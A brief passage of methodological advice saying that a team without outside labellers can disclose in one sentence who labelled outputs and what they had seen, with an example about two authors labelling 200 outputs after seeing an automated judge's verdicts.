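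A team without outside labellers can still disclose in one sentence who labelled the outputs and what they had seen: "Two authors who designed the judge labelled all 200 outputs after seeing its verdicts, and nobody else checked their labels."
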